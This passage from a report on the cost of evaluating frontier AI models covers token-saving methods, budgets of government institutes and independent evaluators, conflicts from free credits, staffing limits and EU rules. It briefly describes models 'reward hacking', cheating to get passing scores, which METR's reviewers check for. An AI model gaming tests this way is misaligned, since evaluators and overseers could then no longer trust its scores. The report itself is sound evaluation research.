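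Forecasts of token use can also save money, though less of it. While an agent is working, *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many tokens it will need. In a replay of recorded runs, this used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget and let as many runs finish. Predictions made before the agent has attempted the task are close to useless. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between predicted and actual cost on a new coding task when the predictions were made without a trial run.

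### Reusing earlier results

Researchers who want to compare ways of combining answers can reuse stored answers instead of paying for new ones. FEval-TTC, a collection by Rumiantsev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), stores 40 answers to every question in 16 datasets from each of 12 models, plus three answers per question from o3-mini. Collecting 20 answers per question from one model could take seven hours on a single dataset, while loading them takes seconds. On a set of algebra questions, a majority vote among 20 of that model's answers was right 79% of the time, while picking the highest-rated answer was right 61% of the time at the same cost.

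Stored answers don't help test a new model, and all the models in FEval-TTC are now old. Stored answers also work poorly for agents, because an agent that takes a different step gets a different result, which the collection won't contain.

Shared logs can also reduce costs indirectly. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for evaluation results, along with tools to convert logs from popular testing software, including AISI's Inspect, to that format. An evaluator could use other people's results to choose medium-difficulty tasks without paying for the first ten runs. If the logs record token use, the evaluator could also work out scores at smaller token caps.

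*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every compression method combined. That claim seems too strong, since reuse would halve the cost and Ndzomga's rule already cuts it by slightly more than half on most agent benchmarks. But unlike Ndzomga's rule, reuse keeps the hard tasks and the absolute scores.

### Discounts and cheaper graders

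Providers offer lower prices to customers who can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced batch services in 2024 at half the usual token price, with results due within 24 hours. At half price, the 1,000-question run that cost $136 in the first example would cost $68. Batches work badly for agents because each step depends on the result of the one before. If every step took a full day, a 100-step attempt would take more than three months.

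Caching is the better discount for agents. It cut the bill for Alderson's 100-step session by 87%, and it doesn't change the model's input.

A cheaper grader can also save a lot. On PaperBench, using o3-mini instead of o1 cut the cost of grading by 92%, to $66 per paper. OpenAI also made a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. This version halves the cost of the attempts and cuts the cost of grading to $10 per paper, but it no longer tests whether the agent reproduced the results.

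How much accuracy a cheap grader loses depends on what it has to judge. In AISI's large-budget study, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers to short academic questions, and nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers. Judging the quality of reasoning is harder. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same model rate reasoning from 1 to 5. Its ratings were within one point of people's 78% of the time, but two ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time.

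The table compares the methods. Where a saving comes from one of the worked examples above, it says so.

| Method | Saving | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions, static tests | 100- to 200-fold | About 2 points of accuracy on average, and almost any chance of finding rare failures |
| Medium-difficulty tasks only, agents | 1.8- to 3.3-fold | Reliable absolute scores, and any sign of new ability on the hardest tasks |
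| Staged testing | Up to 200-fold on HELM, 4-fold in the example | Models that look weak only because the first stage had a small budget |
| Several caps from one long run | More than half in the example | Nothing, if the agent doesn't know its budget |
| Cap at the lowest cost per success | 78% in the example | Tasks that the model solves late |
| Forecast from the start of one agent run | 80% to 95% if it worked | The result, since no forecast beat assuming no further progress |
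| Forecast for many independent attempts | Often tenfold or more | Some accuracy, and any gain from an agent building on its own work |
| Stored responses | Nearly the whole cost | The ability to test a new model |
| Batch discount | Half, on the 2024 terms | Up to a day per request, which rules out most agent tests |
| Caching | 87% in a 100-step session | Nothing |
| Cheaper grader | 92% of grading costs on PaperBench | Some correct grades, especially on open-ended work |

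## How many evaluations can reviewers afford?

With $2 million a year for tokens, an evaluator could test about ten models thoroughly, or about 90 on a broad set of benchmarks like the Intelligence Index. A large government institute can afford that, but most university groups can't. Some independent evaluators rely on free credits from the companies whose models they test. Staff time can also limit the number of evaluations, because people have to build the tasks, fix failed runs and check the results.

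### A $2 million budget

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model attempts each one five times. At $10 per attempt, AISI's average for long agent tasks, one run costs $5,000. Testing the model at four effort settings on ten benchmarks takes 40 such runs, which cost $200,000 and include 20,000 attempts. In general,

*models per year = yearly budget / (benchmarks × settings × tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt)*

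so $2 million pays for ten models. The answer changes a great deal with the plan:

| Change to the plan | Cost per model | Models per year for $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 10 |
| One attempt per task instead of five | $40,000 | 50 |
| One effort setting instead of four | $50,000 | 40 |
| Ten times the tokens, at the highest setting only | $650,000 | 3 |
| Ten times the tokens at every setting | $2 million | 1 |

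These figures leave out grading, hosted computers and staff, and are based on a cost per attempt that stays the same from year to year. If evaluators keep testing models on tasks at the models' time horizon, and the cost of an attempt rises 2.1- to 3.5-fold a year as estimated earlier, the same $2 million would cover three to five models after one year and at most two models after two years.

Frequent releases strain the budget just as much. If a developer released a new version every month, testing all 12 in full would cost $2.4 million a year, and doing the same for five such developers would cost $12 million. The evaluator could instead run the full plan once a quarter and give the other eight versions a short test, with the same token cap but only one attempt per task at one setting. Each short test costs $10,000, so testing one developer's monthly versions would cost $880,000 a year.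 At that rate, $2 million would cover two developers.

### What evaluators have to spend

Government institutes have some of the largest published budgets. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) allotted the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to provide £60 million a year until 2029/30. AISI also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, though this probably helps more with models it can run itself than with models it must access through a company's servers.

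The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to the news site FedScoop. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

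Most of such a budget would go on staff. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. IFP budgeted compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or $5.7 million, which is about 7% of the total.

Independent groups have less money. Impala's charity profile *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* puts METR's 2025 operating budget at around $8.2 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $600,000 for compute in July.

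The next table shows how many models each budget would cover at $200,000 per model. It assumes that 7% of each budget except Epoch AI's grant goes to tokens, as in IFP's plan.

| Budget | Total | Money for tokens | Models per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as IFP would equip it | $84 million | $5.7 million | 28 |
| AISI, 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) | $5.4 million | 27 |
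| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request | $28 million | $1.9 million | 9 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, including a government loan | about $15 million | $1.0 million | 5 |
| METR, 2025 | about $8.2 million | $560,000, plus free tokens | 2, plus any tested with free tokens |
| Epoch AI, compute grant | $600,000 | $600,000 | 3 |

IFP's 8% is a planning assumption rather than a measurement of what evaluations use, so the real shares may be quite different. If attempts used ten times as many tokens, even the $84 million version of CAISI could afford only two full evaluations a year without moving money from elsewhere.

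Epoch AI's $600,000 grant would cover at most three models on its own MirrorCode benchmark, where guaranteeing every attempt its full allowance costs at least $180,000 per model.

Artificial Analysis can cover far more models because it asks each model most questions only once. It repeats questions only in smaller sets, such as one of 40 hard problems that each model tries five times. In early 2025 it tested more than 90 models for about $7,600. The cost per model has risen sharply since then. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by George Cameron of Artificial Analysis, puts the cost of fully benchmarking a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.8 at over $4,000. By the estimate given earlier, testing Claude Fable 5.2 alone cost about three times as much as testing all of the early-2025 models.

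### Who cannot afford to take part

The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation results, sees these prices as a barrier to holding AI companies accountable. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. A publishable PaperBench study, comparing six models with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget.

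This is convincing for universities. HAL's first round cost about $40,000, a fifth of what the $200,000 plan spends on one model. Benchmark designers have also begun to accommodate small budgets. OpenAI made the cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups couldn't afford the full one. ResearchGym, a benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research, limits each task to $10 of model use and a single small GPU.

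The claim is too broad for government institutes. AISI can pay for evaluations far larger than HAL's. Even if every attempt in AISI's large-budget study ran to its cap, the cost estimated earlier, $164,000, would be only about 0.2% of the institute's annual budget. CAISI can afford much less, especially if it has to test foreign models as well as American ones.

Some of the money also pays for repeated work. The EvalEval article describes a developer running a set of benchmarks, an academic group repeating part of it, an auditor paying for it again and a journalist spot-checking the result. Shared logs would help the poorest groups most, but an outside evaluator sometimes has to repeat a developer's test to check that it was run properly.

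### Evaluation beside training

Developers can most easily afford these evaluations. They run their own models at cost rather than at list price, and they have already spent far more on training. The EvalEval article puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. A $200,000 evaluation would be 0.2% to 0.4% of that, and one with ten times the tokens would be 2% to 4%. The leading models of late 2026 probably cost more to train, which would make these percentages smaller.

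A developer may also want to test a model repeatedly during training. Running the $200,000 plan on 20 intermediate versions would cost $4 million at list prices, or 4% to 8% of the same training bill. The share can be much higher for small models. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, includes 154 intermediate versions of each, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues noted that testing every saved version may cost more than the original training.

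In some scientific fields, evaluating a model design costs more than training it once because the evaluation itself includes multiple training runs. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics and biology datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each. That adds up to 960 hours on a high-end GPU, or about $2,400.

For frontier developers, cost is a weak excuse for a small evaluation. Although $2 million is a lot of money for HAL, it is a few percent of what a developer spends on a training run.

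### Free credits and independence

The obvious remedy is for developers to pay for outside tests, which they already do to some extent. METR relies on donations and hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering.

A theft gives some idea of how large this subsidy can be. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to watch and no natural limit on spending. At that pace, a year's use would have been worth about $10 million, more than METR's entire 2025 budget. The thieves used these credits, not METR, but the theft shows how much use the developer had allowed on a single account.

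Free credits let a small non-profit run tests it couldn't otherwise afford. They also give the developer some influence, even if nobody mentions it, because an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result could lose its credits. The evaluator may also test generous companies' models more thoroughly because those tests are free. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. She also said at the time that METR was open to donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still accepts free tokens.

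Other evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Epoch AI does paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark used to compare OpenAI's models with others. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses these ties, which lets readers allow for the conflicts but doesn't remove them. Before taking on a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

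A related problem is that a developer might give a known tester better service than ordinary customers get. Cameron told the podcast Latent Space that Artificial Analysis runs some tests through accounts registered outside its own domain, so that developers can't identify them. This works for any model on public sale, but not before release, when the developer decides who gets access.

An evaluator with plenty of money still depends on developers for that early access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their results less reliable. A government grant for tokens would remove the financial dependence but not these limits.

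### Is money the limit?

METR's procedure suggests that staff time often runs out before compute does. Before a full evaluation, METR sets up access to the model and deals with any quirks in its responses. For an open model, it also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. It then tries the model on a few practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

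METR then launches its roughly 1,000 attempts, six per task. These should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks themselves need fixing. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a passing score by cheating. Automated searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, then several people review them and correct the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

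At $10 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000 in tokens. Five people working on the evaluation for two weeks would cost about $67,000, based on IFP's figure of roughly $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overheads. The number of people is a guess, but the tokens would cost less than even one person working full-time for two weeks.

Reviewing attempts takes a larger share of the work under the $200,000 plan, which has 20 times as many attempts, because setting up the model takes about as long for 20,000 attempts as for 1,000. Over a year, ten models would produce 200,000 attempts. If the automated checks flagged 1% of them and each took 20 minutes to review, the evaluator would need about 670 hours, or less than half of one person's working year. If the checks flagged 10%, it would need four full-time reviewers, at a cost of nearly $1.4 million. It would then spend almost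 as much on checking for cheating as on the attempts, so improving the automated checks could save more than using a cheaper model.

Evaluators can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR introduced an expanded set of tasks in January, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated by the end of February, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them. By May, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It needs longer tasks, and it pays skilled people to do most of its tasks for comparison. If 50 new tasks took 40 hours each, and three people did each one at $120 an hour, the human work alone would cost $720,000.

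IFP's estimate for CAISI may be too low because it assumes that evaluations can run for many years without major updates, letting staff move from building tests to running them. METR's experience suggests that tests of general ability need replacing much sooner. Tests for narrower dangers, such as help with a particular kind of weapon, might last longer.

Ord expects staffing to become a tighter limit on safety evaluations. Asked about their future cost, he said that the compute evaluators can usefully spend is probably growing faster each year than they can sustainably add staff. He also thought METR's work might be more exposed to rising compute costs than other safety tests, because METR is trying to measure longer and longer tasks. These were brief answers in an online discussion, and he stressed how little the available cost data could show.

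Staff shortages are also partly a money problem. Barnes calls hiring the central constraint on METR's research, but adds that fundraising limits hiring to some degree, because METR competes for staff with AI companies, where pay has soared. A grant restricted to tokens would do little for METR, which already gets many of its tokens free, but it might let a university group run its first serious evaluation.

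HAL's decision to pause evaluations of new models and work on reliability fits both explanations. The EvalEval article attributes it to the cost of repeated runs. But HAL also found problems that more runs would not have fixed. On two of its benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. HAL also removed one τ-bench scaffold in December 2025 after its logs revealed leaked test data. People have to read logs to find such faults, and until they do, a larger token budget mostly makes flawed measurements more precise.

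### A few deep evaluations or many shallow ones

Testing only a few models in depth can leave a dangerous model untested, while testing every model cheaply can miss what a dangerous model is able to do. AISI is more worried about cheap tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones could distort decisions about releasing a model.

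A made-up example shows when depth is worth the money. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and four of them have a dangerous capability that usually appears only with a large inference budget. A $200,000 evaluation finds it 90% of the time and a $50,000 evaluation finds it 30% of the time. Each of these plans costs $2 million:

| Plan | Dangerous models tested | Dangerous models found, on average |
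|---|---|---|
| Shallow tests of all 40 models | 4 | 1.2 |
| Deep tests of 10 models chosen at random | 1, on average | 0.9 |
| Deep tests of 10 promising models that include 3 of the 4 | 3 | 2.7 |

Deep testing is worse than shallow testing if the evaluator picks models at random, but more than twice as good if the evaluator picks well. Broad indexes can help with that choice at no cost to the evaluator. A model that scores far below the leaders on the Intelligence Index is unlikely to be the first with a new capability, though it could still be dangerous in a narrow field the index doesn't cover. For an unreleased model, the evaluator would need to run its own short test or rely on the developer's results.

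Shallow testing also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, testing 36 harmless models produces about two false alarms. These are acceptable if they only lead to deeper tests, but more serious if they delay a release.

The most expensive plan, a single $2 million evaluation, could find at most one of the four dangerous models. It makes sense when everyone knows which model matters, or when the goal is to measure how much ordinary evaluations miss. An institute could do this once or twice a year and use the result to set the budget for its other evaluations.

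### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, has some of the most specific published rules on resources for evaluation. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate staff, engineering support and "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also agree to adapt test-time compute so that they don't underestimate a model, and to match the methods that relevant malicious users could apply.

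Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about twice the upper end of METR's typical minimum. The Code doesn't define "adequate" compute, so a developer could claim to comply with a budget of either 1 million or 100 million tokens per attempt. The requirement to match malicious users offers some guidance, since a well-funded attacker could pay for many long attempts. The Code's separate security rules describe non-state attackers with up to €1 million to spend on one operation. Those rules don't apply that figure to evaluations, but such a group could afford 100,000 attempts at $10 each.

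Signatories must also, with a few exceptions, bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate resources. This puts the cost on the developer, which is sensible because it is small compared with the cost of training. But under the European Commission's (2025) definitions, an independent evaluator can have no financial or operational dependence on the developer. An evaluator that uses a developer's compute for one test probably meets that definition, but it is less clear whether one that couldn't keep operating without free tokens does.

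Developers could save a lot of money through an exception in the Code, which doesn't require an outside evaluation for a new version that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new version must score no higher than the earlier model on a set of light benchmarks and show no other sign of greater risk. The Code also allows lighter tests during development, with the full process before release. This resembles the quarterly plan in the budget example, but it could miss a new capability if the light benchmarks use small token budgets.

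Developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they will follow such rules. METR (2025) published a template for a framework that follows the Code. The template has a section on adequate resources for evaluations, though the developer still has to decide how much is adequate.

The EU also needs resources to check the developers' work. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 developers. If each released a new version every month, testing them all under the $200,000 plan would cost $12 million to $36 million a year. The experts called for the AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 people, but they didn't propose a compute budget in their statement.

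The AI Office can at least require developers to provide usable access. Under a 2026 regulation, the European Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity when it orders a developer to open a model for evaluation. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Capacity matters because an attempt that costs $10 may process about 16 million tokens, mostly from the cache. Completing 20,000 such attempts in 20 business days would require processing around 130,000 tokens per second, day and night. A developer's usual usage limits could prevent the evaluation from finishing on time, even if the evaluator had the money.
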